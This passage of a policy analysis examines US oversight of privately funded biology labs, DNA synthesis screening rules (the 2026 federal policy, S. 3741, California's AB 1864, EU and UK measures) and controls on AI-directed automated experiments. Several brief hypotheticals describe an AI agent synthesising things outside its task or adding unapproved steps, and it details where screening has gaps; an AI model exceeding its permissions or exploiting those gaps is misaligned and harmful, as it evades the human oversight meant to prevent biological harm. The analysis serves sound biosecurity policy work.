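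This is fairly close to what Samin asked for six months later, at least as written. It came from a president who says he will never stifle AI, so people can support overseeing private laboratories without wanting to slow AI down.

The strategy seems to have been late. The 2026 policy came out more than eight months after the deadline and dealt with private research in a footnote. The footnote acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take further legislation, and says an interagency group "will" explore options for privately funded work. Officials may have made progress since then without announcing it. But in November the Congressional Research Service still listed new legislation as an option for Congress, and the 2026 screening policy also relies on conditions on federal funding.

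The delay has a legal cause as well as a bureaucratic one. A president can tell agencies what conditions to put on their grants, but generally needs Congress to pass a law before punishing a company that has no grant and has broken no existing law.

### A company with no federal money

Suppose a US company funded entirely by investors runs an AI-directed laboratory that studies a seasonal flu virus, which is not a select agent. The AI system chooses changes to the virus, machines make and test the altered versions, and the company learns which of its antibodies still work against them. The purpose is defensive, but the project could produce a virus that resists treatment, so a reviewer might well consider it potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

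The Select Agent Program applies only if one of the altered viruses meets the description of an agent on its list. The company has to determine this itself. If none of the viruses matches, the company doesn't have to register them, and no inspector would visit.

**The NIH Guidelines** don't apply either. The company would be wise to set up a biosafety committee voluntarily, but it could disband the committee as soon as its members objected to an experiment. NIH would have no reason to know about this, and it couldn't withhold funding because it doesn't give the company any.

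**The 2026 research policy** comes slightly closer to covering the company. It "strongly" encourages unfunded institutions to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts. This could matter to a firm that makes pandemic treatments, because the government is an obvious customer. However, the company has no duty to report the flu project, so officials might never learn of it.

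The company is already regulated in several ways. Workplace safety law protects its staff, and it would need a federal permit to import an infectious virus. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would review its antibodies before it tested them on people. Making a biological weapon is a serious federal crime. Some cities also have their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required permits for genetic engineering since the 1970s, regardless of who funds the work. But none of these federal laws requires anyone outside the company to decide in advance whether the flu experiments are a good idea.

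The company's employees and investors are the most likely to know about the project. A DNA supplier might notice an odd order, or the AI model's developer might notice an odd conversation, as Anthropic did in the five cases Gounder describes. None of these answers would change if the company replaced its AI system with human technicians.

### If the company takes a grant

If the company accepted a $300,000 NIH grant for an unrelated genetic engineering project and changed nothing else, it would also have to follow the NIH Guidelines for its flu work, because they cover all genetic engineering at a funded institution. A biosafety committee would have to review the flu project. The committee could ask what the AI system is allowed to do, and the minutes of its meetings would go online.

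Under the 2026 policy, the company would also have to evaluate all its life-science research and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder once a year, even if investors paid for that work. The public might not see much of what it reports, because the policy lets agencies treat the reports as proprietary business information, although Trump's order called for a public source of information on such research.

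The company would have to disclose the flu project but might not have to stop it, because the policy's ban applies to federal funding. For privately funded work at the same institution, the policy requires a way to identify dangerous research but only encourages procedures to prevent it. The executive order also called for a grant term in which recipients certify that they don't operate or fund certain dangerous research. The term's wording may cover only research abroad, and the term is not on the policy's list of required terms.

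A company that lied about any of this could lose its grant and also be sued under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government out of money. The policy makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is the term the act uses. Courts can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

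Even so, these penalties would hurt a university much more than a start-up. A university that lost its federal life-sciences funding for five years might have to close whole departments. A company that had raised $36 million from investors would lose a grant worth less than 1% of that sum, and perhaps $900,000 in damages if it had lied. It could also avoid the rules by never applying for a grant, an easy choice if its investors already covered all its costs.

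### If the company handles a select agent

If the company with no grant switched from seasonal flu to a virus on the select agent list, it would have to register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before the virus arrived. The agency would know where the laboratory is, the FBI would know who works with the virus, and inspectors could arrive unannounced. A manager who knowingly failed to register would risk prison.

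The NIH Guidelines would still not apply, and the 2026 policy would only encourage the company to review its experiments. The select agent rules control who can hold the virus and how they must secure it, and require advance approval for only a few types of experiment. Inspectors might ask how the company's machines receive their instructions, but using an AI system doesn't by itself trigger extra review.

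Oversight depends heavily on which virus a company works with, and it doesn't always match the danger. One company could do routine work on a select agent under close supervision while another made a flu virus harder to treat with no supervision.

### The laboratory in Reedley

Registration works when a company knows it has to register and is willing to. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that she thought was empty. The warehouse held a working laboratory with close to 1,000 mice and a large collection of biological samples. Some containers had labels naming HIV, malaria and other infections. The business, Prestige Biotech, dealt in pregnancy and COVID-19 test kits and had no licence to operate there.

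A congressional committee that investigated in 2023 found that local officials had struggled for months to get federal help. The CDC eventually inspected the building and reported no select agents, but the committee criticised the agency for not testing the samples. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with selling misbranded test kits and making false statements to the FDA, but not with keeping dangerous pathogens in a warehouse.

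AI does not appear to have been involved. The published accounts describe a badly run test-kit business, which the officer found less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* complains that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have operated until someone discovered them by accident, as happened at Reedley. A private laboratory with no select agents and no federal research grant has no general duty to tell the federal government that it exists, so there was no federal list of such laboratories that should have included Reedley's.

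Unlike Prestige Biotech, Red Queen Bio publicly announced itself and named its investors. If registration were required, Red Queen Bio would probably comply honestly, but the operators of another hidden laboratory like the one in Reedley probably wouldn't register at all. This is a reason to pair registration with a way to find unregistered laboratories, such as checking the records of companies that sell equipment and DNA. A city official found the Reedley laboratory after noticing a garden hose, but a clean automated laboratory with few staff and no mice would give a passing official much less to notice.

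## Controls on DNA synthesis machines and other equipment

Governments can learn much about private laboratories, and stop some dangerous work before it starts, by regulating their suppliers, since even a laboratory unknown to inspectors has to buy from them. In the United States, California's governor signed a compulsory screening law for DNA suppliers on 30 September 2026, and the White House issued the 2026 screening policy five weeks later.

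### From order to record

An order for DNA is a text file of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each nucleotide (chemical unit) in the molecule. Suppliers that screen orders check who sent the file before making the DNA. A university department with a long history of orders needs little checking, but a supplier may ask a company founded last month for evidence that it exists, that the delivery address is a laboratory, and that someone there has a reason to want the DNA.

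Software then checks the sequence in overlapping pieces, because a dangerous stretch could be a small part of a long, otherwise harmless order. Under the 2024 federal framework, each piece was 200 nucleotides long. The software compares nucleotides 1 to 200 with a database of known sequences, then 2 to 201, and so on, which makes 801 pieces in an order of 1,000 nucleotides. It also compares the proteins the DNA could encode. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a piece counted as a sequence of concern if its best match was a federally regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. Without that exception, the software would flag many harmless sequences, since dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.

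When the software flags an order, a person reviews it. Gammack explains that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Most flagged orders will be harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and that two come from people who mean harm. The software flags both, along with 1% of the harmless orders. Reviewers then have about 1,002 orders to check, and a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right 99.8% of the time. Checking them carefully takes discipline, which is a good reason to include fake dangerous orders occasionally.

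If the customer's explanation is convincing, the supplier makes the DNA. Otherwise, it can refuse the order and report it to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States. Either way, the supplier should keep a record of the sequence, the customer and the decision, because an order that looked harmless may look suspicious after the same customer tries to buy something else.

An AI agent could also place an order. The sequence check would work as well as it does for a person, because the software examines only the DNA sequence. The customer check might be less effective, because it covers the company that holds the account. Once a supplier has approved the company, an order from an agent with the password looks the same as one from the head of research.

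The manufacturer of a benchtop DNA synthesizer can check the buyer at the time of sale, but after that the machine may run thousands of jobs that no supplier sees. The buyer might later change owners or give its AI system access to the machine. A check at the time of sale can't account for any of this, so the machine needs some way to check each job.

### From an honour system to a federal framework

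Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice back to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology was dual use. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software for suppliers to use if they wished. In 2009, several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

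The federal health department's 2010 guidance was also voluntary. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the government's "best match" rule classified an order automatically by its single closest match, while Consortium members had a person read the complete list of matches. The government's method used a finer search and gave suppliers a definite rule. A person reading the whole list may notice something that the closest match alone would not show, but reading every list is slow, and two reviewers may disagree about the same order.

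The US Department of Health and Human Services later revised its guidance (HHS, 2023) to recommend that, as knowledge and software improved, screening expand beyond regulated organisms to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The guidance remained voluntary. Gammack calls the Consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system".

The 2024 framework made following the advice a condition of federal funding. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a targeted way to reduce the misuse of biotechnology that AI makes possible. Suppliers vouched for their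 own compliance. They could use commercial, open-source or home-made screening software, according to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

The framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when the pieces that suppliers check would shrink from 200 nucleotides to 50. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a second change due that day, which would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. This matters more now that AI can design sequences with no close natural relative, but it is much harder than checking for resemblance, because biologists often can't tell what an unfamiliar sequence does. Ram wrote on 2 October that the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

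By then the White House had already missed its deadline to revise or replace the framework. Trump's executive order of May 2025 had given officials 90 days, and they took 15 months longer.

### What the 2026 policy requires

The 2026 screening policy keeps the framework's link to federal funding. The biggest change is who decides which suppliers deserve approval. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new system in detail. The system relies heavily on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

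A certified supplier, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier", must screen the sequence in every order of 50 or more nucleotides, using software or a service that NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep its records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards for these requirements and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. It will also send testers to try to get past the screening tools and the suppliers.

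NIST's testing of suppliers is probably the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, because rejecting a test order is much better evidence of careful screening than a supplier's own word. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that tests have found gaps in screening software and that developers have issued fixes. NIST will therefore have to keep repeating its tests.

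Verified screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report to the government any concerns they can't resolve. A supplier therefore can't hide a flagged order to keep a good customer.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop DNA synthesizers, and the new policy also covers their use after sale. A machine must not start any job until a verified screener has checked and approved the sequence the user entered. Some laboratories have good reasons to keep equipment off the internet, and the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

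The requirement partly addresses Samin's fear of a machine that could print any RNA sequence, because the synthesizer needs approval before it prints. But in most cases the approval request will travel over a network, and Samin also worried about equipment connected to the internet. A laboratory can limit this problem by allowing the synthesizer to connect only to the screening service. Owners may also dislike sending their unpublished designs to an outside company. Some screening services encrypt the sequence so that they can check it without reading it.

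The refusal also works against an AI agent. If an agent decided to make something outside its task, the synthesizer would send the sequence to the screener as it would for a human user, regardless of any reasons the agent gave. But the screener checks only for sequences of concern, so it would approve a harmless sequence that nobody had asked the agent to make. It also doesn't check how the laboratory will use the DNA, which is a matter for experiment screening.

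A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payment under the False Claims Act, as it does in the 2026 research policy. A university therefore has a strong reason to restrict where its scientists order DNA, and will probably do so through its purchasing department.

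The government is introducing the requirements in stages over 340 days, so they will be fully in force around 11 October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s coverage, reports the reactions of several biosecurity specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but that some of its key wording was vague and that it would give institutions' biosafety officers a lot of extra work.

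### Buyers and machines outside the policy

Like the research policy, the 2026 screening policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. According to NTI, the text asks officials to apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but provides no means of making that happen.

Some private buyers will be screened anyway. A supplier that sells to both universities and start-ups may find it simpler to screen every order than to run two systems. Esvelt hopes the policy will push the industry in this direction. If Red Queen Bio buys its DNA from a large American supplier, that supplier probably already screens the company's orders.

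A supplier with only private customers gains nothing from certification and can still undercut firms that screen. According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges this problem. The policy helps by taking federally funded customers away from careless suppliers, but the few buyers who cause the most concern are unlikely to be federally funded.

If the flu company imagined in the previous section accepted $300,000 from NIH, it would have to start buying from certified suppliers. It could presumably keep any synthesizer it already owned, because the policy applies to new machines. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that people could still misuse the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to.

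Old machines could take a long time to disappear. If laboratories scrapped a tenth of the remaining machines each year (an illustrative rate), 59% would still be in use after five years and 35% after ten. The owners most likely to accept a trade-in are also those who cause the least concern, such as universities that want the newest model and have to follow the rules anyway.

A manufacturer may be able to add the check to some existing machines with a software update, at least if they connect to a network and the owner agrees to install it. Where an update is impossible, the government could pay for replacements. If there were 1,000 old machines and each replacement cost $50,000 (again, invented figures), replacing them all would cost $50 million, which is small compared with the pandemic losses in the earlier examples. Owners would still have to come forward, because nobody has published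 a complete register of who owns these machines and the policy doesn't create one.

Gronvall is also concerned more broadly that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA, when a dangerous pathogen could come from other sources. She thinks screening is necessary but is one measure among many, and she wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for natural or deliberate pandemics. This is a fair criticism of relying on screening alone, but a weak argument against screening itself, which costs much less than expanding a hospital.

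### Laws that cover every supplier

Only legislation can bind suppliers regardless of who is buying. The leading federal proposal is S. 3741, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. California has already passed its own law, AB 1864, and GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the final version. The two measures work quite differently.

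| | S. 3741 | AB 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or sells synthesizers, to people in the United States | Suppliers and synthesizer manufacturers that produce in California or sell or deliver there |
| Who writes the rules | The Secretary of Commerce, within one year, with a review at least every two years | The 2024 federal framework supplies them |
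| Checks on compliance | Audits, and test orders at random intervals | Suppliers post their own statements of compliance online |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for an individual, $750,000 for a company | $5,000 for each day of violation |
| Status | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026 | Signed on 30 September 2026 |

California's penalty accumulates daily, so a company would owe as much as the federal maximum after 150 days and could owe more than $1.8 million after a year. Under S. 3741, a court could also order a supplier to stop breaking the rules, and a supplier that kept failing audits would lose its certification and, as a result, all its federally funded customers.

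The Senate bill, S. 3741, leaves most of the details to the Commerce Department. The bill sets no minimum length for the sequences that suppliers must check. It requires synthesizer manufacturers to have screening protocols, but doesn't specify whether a machine must block an unauthorised job. The department could copy the 2026 policy on both points or choose something weaker.

The bill goes further than the policy in some respects. Suppliers could submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system, designed to protect customers' privacy, that can detect patterns no single supplier would see. Officials could provisionally add new sequences of concern through a fast procedure, which might use software to scan the scientific literature. The select agent list has no procedure this fast, and an AI-designed threat could well appear in a paper before officials add it to a list.

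To limit the burden on honest customers, the bill would also let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. A new company would have no record, so a start-up like Red Queen Bio might wait longer for its DNA than a university would. The delay would probably be days rather than months, but a company that tests new antibodies every week would notice it.

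S. 3741 has some problems that a committee could fix quickly. The signatories of the June open letter wanted suppliers to keep records of their orders. The bill doesn't explicitly require this, although auditors would find it hard to check a supplier that had kept none. The definition of a supplier covers sales to people in the United States, so an American company's exports seem to fall outside it. The section on penalties also has a small drafting mistake, a reference to a grace period in a subparagraph (C) that doesn't exist.

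S. 3741 does not mention AI and would apply to an AI-operated laboratory as it would to any other customer. A press release from Senator Tom Cotton's office lists the bill's endorsers, including the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and Ginkgo Bioworks, whose automated laboratory GPT-5 directed. Another endorser, Aclid, sells screening services and would gain customers if screening became mandatory.

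PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that a second bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". The mention of foreign commerce suggests it may cover the exports that S. 3741 leaves out. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and synthesizer manufacturer, whether their customers are American or foreign. Under NTI's plan, the Commerce Department would write the rules, as in S. 3741, and NIST would test the screeners.

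Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which would require the sponsors to reintroduce their proposals.

A more modest bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has made more progress. It would direct NIST to develop technical standards for screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House passed it as H.R. 3029, and BillTrack50 shows that it reached the Senate on 21 July 2026 and would authorise $5 million a year for NIST. The bill wouldn't require suppliers to screen, so a careless one could ignore the standards until a later law made screening mandatory. Better standards would make that law easier to write.

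The California Legislature's earlier bill, *Gene synthesis providers* (2020), would have required the state health department to verify that suppliers followed screening rules at least as strong as the Consortium's. Both houses passed it with no votes against it, but the governor vetoed it in October 2021, according to LegiScan's *CA AB70*. AB 1864 instead requires suppliers to follow the federal framework as revised in September 2024 and to post a statement online that they do so. No agency has to check, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

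The framework was partly a set of recommendations, so the law includes a rule that makes some of them binding. A supplier must do anything the framework says it "should" do, but can choose whether to do what is only "encouraged".

The law also relies on the 2024 version of the framework unless the legislature votes to adopt later federal changes. This presumably protects Californians if a future president weakens the federal rules. But five weeks after the governor signed the law, the White House replaced the framework. A supplier with customers in California will have to vouch for its compliance with the old framework, and also seek certification under the new policy if it wants to sell to federally funded laboratories. The stricter parts of the old framework, including the change to 50 nucleotides, take effect in California on 13 October 2027, within days of when the new policy is fully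 in force, so the practical difference may be small by then.

S. 3741 might not remove the overlap between federal and state rules. It would replace voluntary federal guidelines, but its text doesn't mention state laws. Gammack and others who want a single national standard might have to follow both sets of rules.

AB 1864 places no duties on customers. It expressly exempts medical research, drug manufacturing and RNA treatments by anyone who isn't also a supplier or a manufacturer of synthesizers. A California biotechnology company that has its own synthesizer and uses everything it makes would therefore seem to have no duties under the law, though the manufacturer would have to follow the framework when selling the company the machine.

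### Britain and the European Union

DNA is easy to mail across borders, so a national law works better if other countries have similar ones. In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance recommending that DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders, and that buyers choose suppliers that do.

The European Commission proposed a stronger rule in the European Biotech Act of December 2025. It would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the EU to screen whether or not the buyer has public funding, so it would cover the privately funded laboratories that the American policy leaves out. The proposal will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and they can change it substantially before then.

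Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also discusses efforts in New Zealand and suggests that American rules might spread without a treaty. A foreign supplier that wants American customers would have to meet American standards, and once it had paid for a screening system, it might use it for all its customers. Car makers do something similar when they build every car to the rules of their strictest large market. The incentive is strongest for suppliers that want a lot of American business. Under the 2026 policy, suppliers that refused to screen would lose access only to the federally funded part of the market, while under a law like S. 3741 they would lose access to the whole American market. A supplier that sells only within its own region would have no reason to change under either.

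Hopkins also recommends aligning American rules with the standards of the International Organization for Standardization. For example, a supplier in Singapore could then pass one set of tests and sell in several countries. This seems sensible, and it might make screening affordable for more small suppliers.

### Licensing the machines

Every measure so far regulates the seller, but the federal equipment licence that the Belfer Center proposes would also regulate the owner. The government would approve buyers, track transfers and keep a register of owners. A company that wanted a synthesizer would presumably have to say who it was, where it would keep the machine and how it would use it, and the manufacturer couldn't deliver until an official agreed.

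Licensing would help close some gaps in the 2026 policy. It wouldn't depend on federal funding, and it could cover machines already in use if the law gave existing owners a year to register. It would also apply when machines are resold, which matters because start-ups often fail and their creditors sell the equipment. S. 3741 covers resellers, but a bankrupt company selling its only synthesizer may not consider itself a reseller.

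Officials could also use a register to learn that a laboratory exists. If the operators of the Reedley warehouse had openly bought a machine that had to be registered, officials would have had an address to check. But the register wouldn't show what anyone was making. A licensed owner can still misuse a machine, so licensing can only supplement synthesizers that block dangerous jobs.

The hard part is deciding which machines to list. A good candidate would have few enough legitimate owners that officials could read the applications. It would do something important that a laboratory couldn't easily get done another way. Its definition would also have to be clear enough for a manufacturer to know whether a new model was covered.

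Benchtop synthesizers meet these conditions better than any other equipment in an automated laboratory. They perform one recognisable job, the 2026 policy and both legislative texts already single them out, and a laboratory that doesn't want a licence can order its DNA from a supplier. The extra burden on honest users would therefore be fairly light. A definition based on performance could still create a loophole. If the law covered only machines that make DNA above a certain length, some manufacturer would soon sell one with a limit just below it.

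The government could also regulate large-scale production equipment. American exporters already need a licence to send some of it abroad, including fermentation tanks above a certain size, and a domestic register could start from the same technical definitions. But breweries and food companies use fermentation tanks too, and domestic sales far outnumber exports to places that raise concern. Registering the tanks without requiring approval for each purchase might be a reasonable compromise.

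Liquid-handling robots, incubators and robot arms are poor candidates for licensing because they are common in ordinary laboratories. An official reviewing an application for a liquid-handling robot would have little basis for a decision except the applicant's reputation.

A list of equipment also doesn't address Samin's main worry. A robot comes under an AI system's control when someone installs software or gives an agent a password, perhaps years after the sale. The machine's location and owner stay the same, so a register of transfers would show no change. A synthesizer licence could deal with this for one kind of machine by requiring the owner to report any AI system that can send jobs to the machine. If Red Queen Bio has a synthesizer, it would then have to tell the licensing agency whether OpenAI's models could operate it.

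## Oversight of automated experiments and AI access

A DNA supplier knows what it sold and who bought it, but not what the buyer does next. The same harmless DNA could go into a vaccine study or an attempt to make a virus spread more easily. A laboratory that already stores a virus may not need to order any DNA. Mathew's *OmnyraCloud* describes a prototype screening tool for cases where a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to a dangerous experiment without using any synthetic DNA.

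Advances in AI and laboratory methods could also make DNA screening less robust than some of its strongest supporters had hoped. Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, admit this in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They are starting a programme on other parts of the supply chain, including automated laboratories and contract research organisations, which run experiments for paying clients.

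### Whether the machine works and whether it should run

Most safety software in automated laboratories checks that the machines will work properly. James Zou calls this operational safety in his commentary on AutoDNA, a system whose AI agents plan and run DNA experiments. He separates it from biosecurity, which in a laboratory includes asking whether anyone should run the experiment at all. A robot could pass every operational check while carrying out a dangerous experiment, and its precision would make the result more dangerous.

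*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes software that simulates each experiment before the machines start, so that an AI agent can catch mistakes in positions and volumes. The simulation already works, but biosecurity screening is only a future extension. It would recognise when a protocol is going to make DNA or RNA and send it to a screening service.

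A laboratory can also cause harm without moving a robot, for example by giving someone a dangerous protocol to use elsewhere. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that shutting off the machinery doesn't prevent information from leaving, and recommends separate controls so that nobody presents a laboratory's collision controls as a complete biosecurity policy. This worry is realistic, because a company could truthfully describe its emergency stops and spill sensors to a regulator at length without saying which experiments it would refuse.

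The two kinds of safety overlap where a laboratory holds dangerous material, because a leak there is both a technical failure and a threat to the public. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes mandatory cleaning between operations and sensors that trigger more cleaning if they detect contamination. These measures would reduce the danger from an accident but wouldn't help anyone decide whether the experiment was worth doing.

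### Checking who is asking

Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before running them, and Turner quotes this recommendation with approval. A full oversight system would need to do more. It could also verify the requester, require a named person's approval above a certain level of risk, limit the instructions the AI system can give, log every action, keep the power to pause, and report concerns.

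Suppose a cloud laboratory receives two requests from customers who want an AI agent to choose each round of experiments. A drug company wants to compare 300 mixtures for making a harmless protein, and a two-year-old start-up wants to test its new antibody against altered versions of a virus.

The laboratory operator is best placed to check customers because it signs the contract. According to Brockmann and colleagues, new users generally have to give personal details, an academic or commercial affiliation and a means of payment. The drug company has been a customer for years, so the operator only confirms that the request came from an authorised employee. For the start-up, the operator looks up the company, speaks to the founders by video and asks for a signed statement from whoever is responsible for biosafety there.

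These checks cost little compared with the service. The forum essay *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* reports that contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main providers, start above $250,000 a year. If checking a new customer took ten hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it would add 0.4% to a first-year bill of $250,000. The essay also describes a long onboarding process in which the provider's staff ask about the protocol and its purpose, so anyone planning to make a pathogen would face difficult questions.

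A determined state could probably pass customer checks anyway. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that a laboratory can do much to verify a claimed affiliation, and note that a secret weapons programme could place its request through a genuine university. They expect the checks to be more of an obstacle for a terrorist group. Governments could help by telling laboratories which institutions to refuse, since a start-up can't gather that intelligence itself. The AI developer can verify its account holders, but it may not know who the laboratory's customers are.

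A rule for cloud laboratories alone would cover very few companies. A 2025 RAND survey identified 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide. The forum essay argues that most of these are internal company platforms, and that only a handful, chiefly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo, sell access to outside scientists. The essay treats contract research organisations as a greater concern, because work with pathogens tends to be custom work that suits human technicians better than robots. A sensible rule would therefore apply to anyone who does biological experiments for hire, whether or not they use robots.

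Red Queen Bio isn't known to sell laboratory services, so a rule about customers might never apply to it. At a company that uses its own machines, an employee or an AI agent requests the experiment, and verifying the requester means controlling who has a password.

### Screening the experiment

To screen an experiment, a laboratory needs a complete description of it, including the materials, steps and purpose. Software compares the description with a set of rules and approves the request, refuses it or refers it to a person. Checking one ingredient or step at a time isn't enough. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype that converts protocols from several formats into a single map of the workflow and checks the whole map. Gault and Mathew both built their tools in short projects, so the tools show that the idea is feasible but provide little evidence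 of how well it would work.

*PEN-STACK* (2026) reports a small test of a more developed system, for AI agents that design changes to genomes. The system screens each design before it releases any protocol. Of eight test designs, the screen passed four treatments, including gene therapies for two forms of haemophilia. It refused or flagged three known hazards, and referred one design, meant to make a pathogen spread more easily, to a human reviewer. All eight results were correct, but the same eight designs had served as the specification for the screen's rules. Nobody has measured how often the screen would make mistakes on other designs.

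In the hypothetical case, the drug company's request passes within seconds. The start-up's request involves altered viruses, so the software sends it to a reviewer.

The operator would do the screening and pay for it. The largest cost is probably reviewers' time. If a laboratory received 5,000 requests a year, referred 2% of them and spent three hours on each referral, the reviews would take 300 hours, or about two months of one person's work. A public authority would have to decide which experiments need review, because otherwise each laboratory could choose rules that suited its business. The authority could also send fake requests to test the screening. AI developers can add an earlier check by having their models refuse to plan dangerous work, although a customer might write the protocol without a model.

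Screening can fail if the description is wrong. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes another screening system for genome design and lists its limits. The system relies on the structured plan being filled in correctly and honestly. The operator sets the thresholds and each user's level of access. After approving a plan, the system has no role in what the laboratory does next.

A laboratory can deal with that last gap by comparing the machines' instructions with the approved plan. According to *Safe-SDL*, Emerald checks commands against authorised experiment definitions. This kind of check should catch the start-up's agent trying to add an unapproved step, but it would not catch a dangerous step already in the approved plan.

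A customer might also divide a project among several laboratories, so that each one sees only a harmless part. Better software at any one of them wouldn't solve this. The laboratories, or an authority they report to, would have to compare records.

### Approval by a named person

The reviewer who receives the start-up's request asks why the company needs altered viruses, what they could do and whether the company could answer the same question with a safer material. After two days of discussion, the start-up agrees to use harmless stand-ins. The reviewer approves 40 versions by name and signs the decision.

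A signature makes one person answerable, and a reviewer who may have to explain a decision later will probably read the request more carefully. AutoDNA's Haibo Chen also wants this step. An operator could use the seven outcomes in the 2026 research policy, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, to decide which requests need a signature. Even a company with no federal grant would then be applying those outcomes.

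Requiring approval for every experiment would be very expensive. Ginkgo's laboratory ran about 165 experiments a day with GPT-5. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take more than 80 hours a day, or ten full-time reviewers working every day of the week. But GPT-5 planned those experiments in six rounds over six months, so one reviewer could have spent two full days on each round, or 12 days in total. Each approval would have to set limits on ingredients and amounts, because nobody would review each mixture separately.

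The laboratory's own biosafety officer could review most work. That officer may find it hard to refuse a project the chief executive has promised to investors, so the riskiest requests should go to an independent expert or a public authority. Outside review costs more and might delay the start-up's antibody by weeks, which is a good reason to reserve it for a small number of experiments.

As with DNA orders, the usual failure is a reviewer who approves everything, and the occasional fake request would help here too.

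### Limiting what the AI system can do

Approving an experiment doesn't settle how much freedom the AI agent should have in running it. An operator could treat reading results, proposing experiments, starting machines and ordering materials as four separate permissions. The drug company's agent might get the first three, since all its ingredients are harmless. The start-up's agent could read results and choose among the 40 approved versions, but not add new ones.

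The most detailed proposal for deciding who gets access to what comes from NTI. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort biological AI tools into four risk levels, and require more from users as the risk rises:

- **Level 1:** anyone can have the complete tool, including the code and the trained model.
- **Level 2:** users show who they are and that they belong to an institution or group with a legitimate interest.
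- **Level 3:** users also give a reason for wanting the tool, and the developer checks their identity more carefully, perhaps by video call or with a government document.
- **Level 4:** users need a specific project that requires the tool, with evidence such as a grant or a colleague who can confirm the plans.

Those requirements apply to people who want their own copy of the tool. Someone who uses it remotely, through a connection the developer controls, faces the requirements of the level below, so remote use of a level 4 tool needs only a level 3 check. The lower requirements make sense because a developer can watch what remote users do and cut them off, but can't recall a downloaded copy.

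Cloud laboratory customers should not get the lighter checks allowed for the remote option, even though they too never own the machines. Carter and Butchello wrote their user checks for tools that exist only on a computer, and they warn that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight. They also note that DNA suppliers already do more checking for their riskiest orders than the framework includes at level 4, often requiring signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. A laboratory that makes the DNA and then experiments with it should presumably check its customers at least as thoroughly as a supplier that only ships it.

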